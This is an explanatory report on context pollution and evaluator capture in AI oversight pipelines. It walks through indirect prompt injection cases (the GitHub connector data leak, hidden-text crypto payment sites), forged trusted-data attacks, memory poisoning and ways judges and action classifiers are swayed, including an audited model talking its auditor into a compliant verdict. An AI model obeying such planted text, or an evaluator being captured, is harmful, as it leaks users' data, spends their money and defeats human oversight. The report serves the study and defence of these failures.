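# Context pollution and evaluator capture in AI oversight pipelines

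## The parts of an oversight pipeline and the two ways it goes wrong

An AI oversight pipeline is the sequence in which a language model takes in text and produces an output or action, an evaluator judges the result, and people or software respond to the verdict. Developers build these pipelines because language models now also work as agents, calling software tools in a loop to edit files, run commands and send messages, often faster than anyone could follow. An evaluator has to check the results. It can be another model, a set of automated tests, or a person who approves the results.

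The chain can fail at the input or at the verdict. A model's *context* is all the text it reads before producing its next output, including instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier replies. *Context pollution* occurs when untrusted, false, stale or irrelevant material in the context makes the model behave worse. *Evaluator capture* occurs when an evaluator's verdicts systematically follow something other than the quality it is meant to judge, usually to the benefit of the system being judged.

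### A coding agent and a public thread

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The project keeps its bug reports on GitHub, a site for hosting code, where strangers can comment on them. The agent reads the report and its comments, looks through the code and proposes a command, such as one that installs a package and reruns the tests. An evaluator reads the command before it runs and allows or blocks it.

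Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) built a test set for this situation in *Twin Agent*. They started from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that an agent must resolve with a patch, and added text to the issues telling the agent to write or delete a file. They worry that a hostile issue could lead a bug-fixing agent to plant a backdoor in the code. A thread can also do harm without hostile intent, for example by including a confident wrong diagnosis or a workaround for a version that nobody runs any more.

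Pipelines much like this are already in use. Anthropic describes one in the "auto mode" of its coding agent. A probe scans tool outputs before they enter the agent's context and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent. A second model then takes the place of a human approver, checking each proposed action against a set of criteria before it runs.

### One sequence of tokens

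A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and every comment in the issue thread. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, contrasts this with ordinary computing, where hardware and operating systems keep code separate from data. A processor, for example, can refuse to execute a region of memory that holds only data. A language model's architecture has no equivalent safeguard. Developers can put markers around the outside text or tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but in Shaw's view these measures make attacks harder without separating instructions from data. This lack of separation allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read.

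An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score, compare or classify an AI system's outputs, is built the same way. Its prompt is a single sequence containing the *rubric* (the written criteria it should apply), the item to judge and usually some surrounding material. Whoever writes the item therefore writes part of the judge's input.

### Notation for actions and verdicts

Hu and colleagues split an agent's context into three regions and write its action as

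A = π(T, U, I)

where π is the agent, treated as a function from text to action. (They add a time index, because the regions can change from step to step.) The evaluator's side needs a matching formula:

v = J(r, x, z)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | trusted text | the developer's request and standing instructions |
| U | untrusted text, which someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered | the issue thread |
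| I | interaction history | the agent's notes so far and the commands it has run |
| A | the agent's action | the proposed command |
| r | rubric | "allow only commands that the task needs" |
| x | item judged | the proposed command again |
| z | surrounding context that the evaluator sees | the request, perhaps the agent's explanation, perhaps the thread |
| v | verdict | allow or block |

The action A has to depend on U, since an agent that ignored the thread could not fix the bug it describes. So pollution means that A depends on U or I in a harmful way. The definition includes the history I because the agent's notes carry forward whatever it took from the thread, and by the tenth step a stranger's claim may look like the agent's own conclusion.

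Harmful dependence is easy to say and hard to test for. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, offer a condition for one kind of it. Take an agent whose job is to reach a decision, such as a score for a submitted paper. Let q be the user's query, d the untrusted data and J(q, d) the decision. Now add to d some material δ that leaves the correct answer where it was, for instance a sentence about how highly leading experts regard the paper. The agent has "judgment integrity" if

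J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ. The authors keep this apart from the case in which an agent mistakes a sentence in the data for a command from its user. Swaying a judgment takes no command at all.

A paper-reviewing agent is already an evaluator, so the condition applies to it with little change. If r is held fixed and x or z changes only in some respect that r does not cover, v should not change. The evaluator is captured if v depends on anything that r does not cover.

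Some failures fall outside that definition. An evaluator that misreads one command in twenty at random is just noisy. If r covers only file deletion, a faithful evaluator will pass a command that uploads the developer's passwords, and whoever wrote r is at fault. Some dependence on z is also legitimate, because an evaluator must know the task to judge whether a command serves it. Claims of fact are harder to classify. A comment in the thread claiming that the project's maintainers approved a certain package is highly relevant if true but worthless if a stranger made it up, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone.

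### Evaluators, and what hangs on their verdicts

The evaluator in the example is an *action classifier*, a model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. A *reward model* is trained to predict people's preferences, and developers use its score to train another model. LLM judges rank chatbots and vet training data, among other tasks. Test suites run code and count failures. People rate, review and approve. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes its main distinction between criteria defined mathematically and criteria that a human or another AI system must apply by judgment.

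One useful way to classify evaluators is by the information they receive. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) does this for one benchmark of tool-using agents. The benchmark's scorer has the correct final state and the list of required actions. A plain LLM judge gets only the transcript and the log of tool calls, and a second judge also gets the policy document. A fourth evaluator checks whether the agent committed a change when the task called for one. The paper also avoids naming evaluators after their intended functions. A judge that receives the policy document doesn't count as a judge of policy compliance until someone has measured what its verdicts depend on.

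Four kinds of consequence depend on v. The most immediate is whether an action may proceed. Shaw calls the point between a proposed tool call and its execution the "chokepoint", the one place where an evaluator can veto an action regardless of what the model has inferred.

Verdicts also serve as training reward, and an evaluator's errors can then carry over to the next model, because training pushes it towards whatever scored well. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes the problem that arises when developers use a judge to filter a system's training data or rank its search results, and then use the same judge to grade the finished system. A high grade may then mean only that the system has learned to imitate the judge.

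Evaluators' verdicts also determine benchmark scores. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a jury of several language models, partly so that no single developer's model can bias the results towards related models. MLCommons keeps the jury's membership confidential because a developer could otherwise use the same jury to filter its own product's outputs and get a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces how scores reach buyers, investors and regulators, few of whom can inspect a model's capabilities themselves. Finally, verdicts decide whether a model is released, since the leading developers, as the same paper notes, have tied their deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds.

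An evaluator can be badly wrong at any of these points without looking wrong. Shaw scored the stored records of 258 attack runs twice. The first scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, and it reported a success rate of 21.7%. The second also checked what the agent had used the tool for, and the rate dropped to 1.2%. Legitimate tasks often need the same tool, typically a database query, so the first scorer had marked agents as compromised when they had resisted the attack and done their work. This is an unusual case of capture, because the error made the agents look worse and nobody had gamed the scorer, but the verdict still depended on which tool the agent used rather than on whether the attack had worked.

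### Where the two terms come from

Engineers were using the term "context pollution" before they had agreed on what it meant. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a September 2025 post on choosing what goes into a model's context, warns that context windows of all sizes will be subject to it for the foreseeable future. The post suggests remedies, such as summarising a long conversation or handing side tasks to separate "subagents", but doesn't define the term. *Context Engineering 2.0* (October 2025) uses it just as loosely. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, defines it as useful information getting buried under noisy output such as test logs. The page distinguishes this from the closely related "context rot", a decline in performance as less relevant detail fills the conversation.

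Researchers then narrowed the term. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, point to Anthropic's post for the concept, but they mean something more specific: a model over-conditions on its own earlier replies, so that an error in one reply turns up again in later ones. In their opening example a user gets code for one method of clustering data and then asks for a different method, and the model carries over a setting from the first that breaks the second. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) turns the narrow sense into an inequality, which holds on average over conversations:

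P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

Other sources use the term broadly. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026) builds its polluted contexts from misleading history, sheer length and bloated system prompts. NHIMG's trade glossary entry, *Context Window Pollution*, also counts adversarial text. The security field has a separate name for deliberate manipulation, "context poisoning", as in *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The broad sense suits an oversight pipeline better, because a bad command does the same damage and the evaluator has to stop it whether an attacker's comment or the agent's own misreading led to it.

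"Evaluator capture" has a shorter and patchier history. The phrase borrows from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Dave and colleagues use it in a similar sense, for the risk that an evaluator's income from the companies it evaluates will spoil the information everybody else relies on. They compare this to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers they rated. They also simulated this capture in a market for AI models, where a company can pay to submit several versions and keep the best score. With N noisy scores of mean μ and spread σ, the expected best is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), so a company can pay for a higher place without improving its model. In two paired runs with language models playing the firms, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008. Dave and colleagues acknowledge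 that two runs show a direction at most.

*The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026) applies the term "capture" to the judging model rather than the institution. This may be the first such definition, though an earlier one could easily exist. A judge rates how well a piece of reasoning supports its claims, from 1 to 5. The paper rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, subtracts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and counts the judge as captured if the result exceeds 0.5. For example, a wrong answer rated 4 gives (4 − 1)/4 − 0 = 0.75, so the judge counts as captured.

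This definition is ambiguous because the paper describes the right-or-wrong figure in one place as the judge's own verdict and in another as ground truth. The two readings give opposite results in the worst case, where a judge gives top marks to a wrong answer and also declares it right. The index is then 1, complete capture, if the figure is ground truth, but 0, which the paper treats as optimal evaluation, if the figure is the judge's own verdict.

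Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blogger's informal experiment, is closer to what most people would mean by capture. An AI auditor correctly found that the evidence for a certification fell short. The model under audit conceded that the record did not prove its strongest claim but argued that certification with a disclosure would be reasonable. In one in eight cases, the auditor then changed its verdict to compliant. Auditors should change their minds when they learn something, but here the reply had conceded the auditor's point about the evidence.

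### Why the two failures belong together

The evaluator in the running example is there to catch a polluted agent. The programmer Simon Willison names two dangers in letting agents run unattended: accidents, such as deleting the wrong files, and malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads. A sound evaluator blocks the command in both cases without having to identify the cause.

Whatever misled the agent can also reach the evaluator, either directly if z includes the issue thread or second-hand if z includes the agent's explanation of why the command is necessary. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* has the most direct evidence of this and describes pollution as "contagious". Its method uses a second model to review a conversation, and the reviewer begins by working out what the user has asked for. When the reviewer could see the assistant's earlier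 replies during that step, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no reviewer. Telling it to rely only on the user's stated requirements did not close the gap, so the method withholds the replies instead. This reviewer differs from an evaluator in that it repairs a context rather than issuing a verdict, and the mistakes in the replies were unintentional.

Huang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with an actual judge. They had GPT-5 compare answers that a model wrote with its old replies in context against answers it wrote without them. They worried that the old replies might distract the judge too, so they also ran a version of the judge that saw only the user's messages. The judge rated the answers written without the old replies somewhat lower in quality when it saw the whole conversation, but often rated the two about equal when it saw only the user's messages. The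 verdict, v, therefore changed with what the judge was shown, z. It is hard to say which verdict is better, since a judge that sees less can also miss a real reference to something earlier.

An oversight pipeline is less safe when the same cause makes both the agent and the evaluator fail. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command in 2% of tasks, and the evaluator's false-negative rate (the share of bad items it lets through) is 5%. If the two fail independently, a harmful command runs in one task in a thousand. If the text that misled the agent also raises the evaluator's false-negative rate to 50% in those cases, a harmful command runs in one task in a hundred, and testing the evaluator on ordinary bad commands would not reveal the increase.

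The obvious remedy is to withhold the thread from the evaluator, but the evaluator may then lack context it needs. A command that looks strange on its own may be the correct fix, and the explanation may be in the thread.

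## How instructions in outside content redirect an agent

The simplest way for an issue thread to mislead an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the thread instead of typing them to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction may not break any rule. Reading a file and sending an email are ordinary work for an agent, but they become harmful here because a stranger asked for them.

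### From a planted comment to a tool call

In May 2025 an exploit of this kind came to light in GitHub's official MCP server, a connector through which agents use GitHub. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for attaching tools to language models.) Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes what the connector made possible. The attack has five steps:

1. Someone plants text. On a public project, an attacker can file an issue like anybody else.
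2. The agent retrieves it. The developer asks the agent to look through the open issues, and the agent fetches them with a tool.
3. The text joins the context. The software running the agent adds the tool's result to the sequence that already holds the developer's request.
4. The model treats part of the text as a request. Models follow instructions written in ordinary language, and they can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.
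5. A tool carries out the request with the user's rights. The agent opens the developer's private repositories and copies material from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code), where the attacker can read it.

GitHub's access checks don't stop this, because every call comes from an account authorized to make it. In the notation A = π(T, U, I), the agent has treated part of U as if it were T.

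The term "prompt injection" is older than the agents this section describes. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoning a translation because the text to translate contained a contrary instruction. Within days, strangers were using the technique to steer a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which replied automatically to any mention of remote work. One reply said "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

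In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, at a time when most people still pictured the attacker as the person typing. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Invisible text on a web page affected Bing's chat sidebar when a user opened it next to the page. An attacker could also wait for a search to retrieve the text, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also noted that an attacker may only need to state a goal, since a capable model can work out the steps, and that this gets easier for the attacker as models improve.

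### The confused deputy

The problem in step 5 was known in computer security as the "confused deputy" decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it, because the program had permission to write there even though the user did not.

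Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He favoured capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he didn't have.

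An agent is a deputy in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, acting with the developer's rights on input that comes partly from a stranger. But the compiler ran a fixed program, and an engineer could point to the line where the user's file name came in, which isn't possible with an agent because a request can appear anywhere in the text and take any form. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his view, engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with language models they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

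Willison took the name in the post's title from SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's name between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database treats whatever follows as a command. One fix is to escape the special characters by putting a marker in front of each quotation mark, so that the database treats it as part of the name. A better fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the value separately, so the value cannot alter the command.

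Both fixes depend on SQL's formal grammar, in which only certain known characters can turn data into a command. English has no such characters to escape, because a sentence becomes an instruction through its meaning.

Goodside proposed separating untrusted text from instructions by wrapping it in JSON, a data format with strict rules about quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found a way past it. Willison wanted an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data, but a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already had two slots and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such a separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on existing architectures. Training and filtering can make a model much less likely to obey a planted sentence, but they can't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out injected database commands.

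### What an attacker needs to steal data

If nobody can guarantee that step 4 will fail, it makes sense to ask what the attacker needs in the other steps. For data theft, Willison lists three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data
- it reads untrusted content
- it has some way to communicate with the outside

He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Each condition is unremarkable alone, and an agent that lacks any one of them can't leak secrets to a stranger this way. GitHub's connector met all three on its own because it could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests.

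The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to meet by accident. Loading an image from a web address sends a request to whoever owns that address, and the request can carry data. A link that the user clicks can do the same. Vendors have still had the most success in removing this condition. Willison counts more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took. Vendors can't rely on this fix when users combine tools themselves, such as one that reads email and another that fetches web pages, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

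The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or pay an invoice needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do the damage, not private data or a return channel. The bug-fixing agent with its proposed install command is open to this kind of attack even on a project with no secrets.

### How much of this is on the web

Planted instructions are hard to search for because their telltale phrases also appear in articles explaining the problem. In April 2026, Google described how its security researchers searched for well-known phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Much of what they found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and requests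 that AI systems stay away. The malicious category, which covered data theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google described the attacks as unsophisticated and mostly the work of individual site owners experimenting or joking. It did not publish the counts behind the percentage, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, supply the missing counts for an earlier snapshot. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches. Of these, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages in a million, which is a minimum because a phrase search misses injections that use other wording.

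Site operators wrote 81% of these injections, many of them in technical headers that browsers never display. Comments and other user contributions made up 1.8%. The injection in the bug-fixing example arrives in a user comment, but a crawl of ordinary web pages is a poor guide to what strangers post on a code-hosting site. A larger collection of 15,387 cases includes results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. About 4,000 of those cases were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to unmask bots, and roughly 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation.

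Most instructions injected into outside content don't work very well. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the markup helped them tell what each piece of text was for. The models were writing summaries, so a successful injection spoiled a summary rather than causing a harmful action.

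Sources disagree about whether organised attackers are behind the malicious cases. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents ten live sites found by the security company Forcepoint, including one with step-by-step directions for a $5,000 payment and another with a command to delete files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. That fits Google's post, but Sewani's leans the other way, arguing that templates shared across sites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues confirm the sharing, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases. But the template on the most pages, found on 373 hosts, contains nothing worse than a request for random numbers, which looks more like people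 copying a known trick than like a campaign.

### Attacks with money at stake

By July 2026 there was better evidence of deliberate crime. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to land on their sites. One site posed as the documentation for a Python software library. In hidden text, the attackers told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed them to pay a cryptocurrency wallet. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct agents to rank it first.

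Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models. Four made the payment. Two models wrongly rated the imitation DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The models' vulnerability therefore depended partly on what else was in the context.

Mascellino names no victim, and a $3 payment by an unattended agent could easily go unnoticed. Exploits of well-known products are better documented. In mid-June 2025, Willison noted that researchers had reported exploits of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot, as well as the GitHub connector, in the preceding few weeks. The attacks worked on products people were using, and vendors had to respond, but they were researchers' demonstrations. There is much stronger evidence that the attack works than there is of how much anyone has lost to it.

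### How often attacks succeed against current models

Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a public contest with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several leading developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and control of a computer through its screen. Contestants could revise their text after seeing how the agent responded. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system do what the attacker wanted, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

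In 34 of the 41 scenarios, success also required that the agent's final reply give the user no hint of what had happened. When such an attempt succeeded, a person who approves an agent's work based on its closing summary would have seen no sign of a problem.

Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are therefore 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. This is a fair point about information, but it is less convincing about skill, because the rates average over all contestants and they note that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results.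 An expert with the same information would probably beat the average.

Three tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate of attacks depends on the attacker. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. In a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, the success rate for a single attempt was 4.7%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards.

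More recent figures come mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attempts to redirect the model succeeded in a constrained coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

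The coding result didn't hold for Opus 4.8 in May. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker built with Gray Swan's Shade tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, and safeguards cut that to 2.09%. A stronger attacker seems a more likely explanation for the change than a weaker model.

Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still on a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, which suggests that nobody tailored them to the model under test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% after 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n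 rule of thumb, that result is still compatible with about 2.3% of similar scenarios being breakable, and it can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Gray Swan has kept repeating its contest, most recently in August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model developer Reflection's account of its own system, describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agent software in production.

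### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Small rates matter because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts. Under that assumption, a defence that stops 99% of attacks gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The published results can be used to check whether attempts are independent.

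| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

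The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and by a lot at large k, probably because p is an average over very different scenarios. If 37% of the Opus 4.5 scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the rest succeeded 7.5% of the time, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%. After ten attempts it would be 34%, very close to the 33.6% reported, and after 100 the attacker would have broken almost all of the breakable 63%. Other mixtures might fit as well, but this one shows how the curve can flatten without the model getting any better at resisting. If scenarios do vary like this, the single-attempt rate overstates the risk for the safest tasks and understates it for the most vulnerable ones.

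Repeating an attack text that has already failed on a model adds little, because it will often fail again. But an attacker who can see the model's response learns from it, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed. In the Gray Swan contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so neither effect dominated overall, though totals across hundreds of people may hide both. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining a text is likely to cause some.

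On the open web, an attacker usually gets many attempts by planting one text that many agents read. If N agents read it and each obeys with probability p, the expected number of hijacked agents is Np, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If p is 0.2% and 10,000 agents read the text, an average of 20 would be hijacked. But agents running the same model on the same text tend to obey or resist together, so the actual number could be close to zero for one page and in the thousands for another.

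## How false data, stored memory and a model's own replies mislead it

Developers train models to resist planted commands and build filters to catch them, but text can also mislead an agent without giving it a command. The agent may rely on a false claim in a stranger's comment, a false claim it copied into its notes, or a wrong answer it gave earlier. Because it carries on with the task its user set, there is little sign that anything has gone wrong.

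### False data in trusted fields

An agent reading a GitHub issue thread sees comments written by users and author names supplied by GitHub. If a developer tells the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, it relies on those names to decide which comment to follow.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call fields like the author's name trusted data, because a tool or the agent's own software generates them. In agent data injection, outside text imitates the layout of the agent's data so that the model mistakes part of the text for a trusted field. Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text. A successful attack has roughly this effect:

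LLM(I, D_T, D_U + D_A) ≈ LLM(I, D_T + D_A, D_U)

The attacker put D_A in the untrusted data, but the model responds as though it were in the trusted data. If D_A were a command, the model would respond as though it were part of the instructions, I.

A language model, unlike a database parser, has no exact rule for where a field ends, so even an inexact imitation of a field ending can mislead it. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this attack on six products.

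| Products | What the outside text imitated | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | a button's identifier | clicked a button the attacker had picked |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | a comment's author | took a stranger's command for the maintainer's fix |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | the record of an earlier tool call | moved to merge harmful code it had never read |

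By default, the three coding agents ask the user before running a command. They asked here too, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged record and made the merge look safe. The user, who was the evaluator in this pipeline, had received the same false data through the agents' explanations.

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases, with questions such as who wrote the first comment, to measure how often models make this mistake. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on structured records and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web pages.

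A further test used an agent running on GPT-5.2 in a simulated workplace with email, files and banking. Without added defences, 49.1% of 108 data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 planted commands. A filter trained to detect planted commands caught 326 of the 935, but none of the data attacks, which contain nothing that resembles a command. A second defence used a model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks because the agent was doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them.

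The strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, was the one defence that stopped every data attack. The agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks with this defence, down from 86.5%.

The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The planted commands came from a public benchmark published in 2024, so developers had time to train against commands like them, and adaptive attackers can still get newer models to follow planted commands. The data attacks were new. Training might reduce their success rate too, but the model would have to learn which parts of its data to trust, as well as to ignore commands in the data. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team knew of no fix, shipped or planned. The outlet found no public report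 of anyone using the attack outside research.

### From a web page to a later session

Forged data in a context disappears when the session ends, unless the agent saves it. Many agents have a long-term memory, usually a set of files that their software loads or searches in later sessions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied how a false statement gets into this memory in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. One of their test cases concerns passport-saml, a real software package for handling logins. The false statement takes this route:

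1. The agent wakes on a schedule, without a request from its user, and browses a forum. A post recommends a particular version of the package as ready for production. That version has a published security flaw, but the comments all endorse it.
2. The post enters the context that the agent uses to talk with its user, because OpenClaw runs background checks in the same session. The user sees nothing, since the software hides checks that end without an alert.
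3. The user later asks the agent to save what it has learned that day. The agent writes the recommendation into its notes, and nothing in the software makes it record the source.
4. In a new session, the user asks for advice about upgrading the package. The agent has the note in its context and recommends the flawed version.

A false post only has to look credible to mislead an agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an isolated copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They used nine false posts about insecure software versions, risky financial protocols and invented academic papers. Five agents with different configured personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts. In one experiment, the researchers directed the agents to the false post, and in another they placed it among 19 harmless ones.

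| How the user asked the agent to save | False post saved | Agent misled in a new session | Saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled, 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request naming the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

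The row of zeros is a control. Agents that had saved nothing never gave the bad advice in a new session, so the other rows do reflect memory. The 75.6% figure comes from the most explicit request, with agents sent straight to the false post. Ordinary browsing is closer to the last two columns. Five agents and nine posts make 45 runs per condition, which fits the percentages, so 17.8% is eight runs.

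These figures are for agents without web search. When the agents could search before answering, the 75.6% rate fell to 42.2%. The rate fell most for the financial protocols, from 73.3% to 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues had invented those protocols, and finding no trace of a protocol in a search is probably a warning sign. For software, the rate fell only from 80% to 60%, even though public advisories list the flaws. The agents chose whether to search, and some that did still trusted the post.

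Agreement among commenters misled the agents more than a moderator's name on the post did, and an attacker can fake that agreement by opening several accounts. In single-session tests, the post misled the agent configured with a bold personality 61.1% of the time and the sceptical one 16.7%.

The study covers one model and a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. A later update removes some background activity from the session record, though the agent still processes outside content in the same session. Zhang and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether each answer showed that the agent had been misled, and they checked a sample by hand.

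Once a false note is in memory, deleting it may not be enough, because the agent can write further notes based on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, separates the two problems. For all later sessions in which an agent retrieves false material, it calculates three shares:

PE + PR + PP = 1

PE is the share of sessions in which the material came only from the original entries, PR is the share in which it came only from other entries, and PP is the share in which it came from both. Deleting the original entries would fix only the sessions counted in PE.

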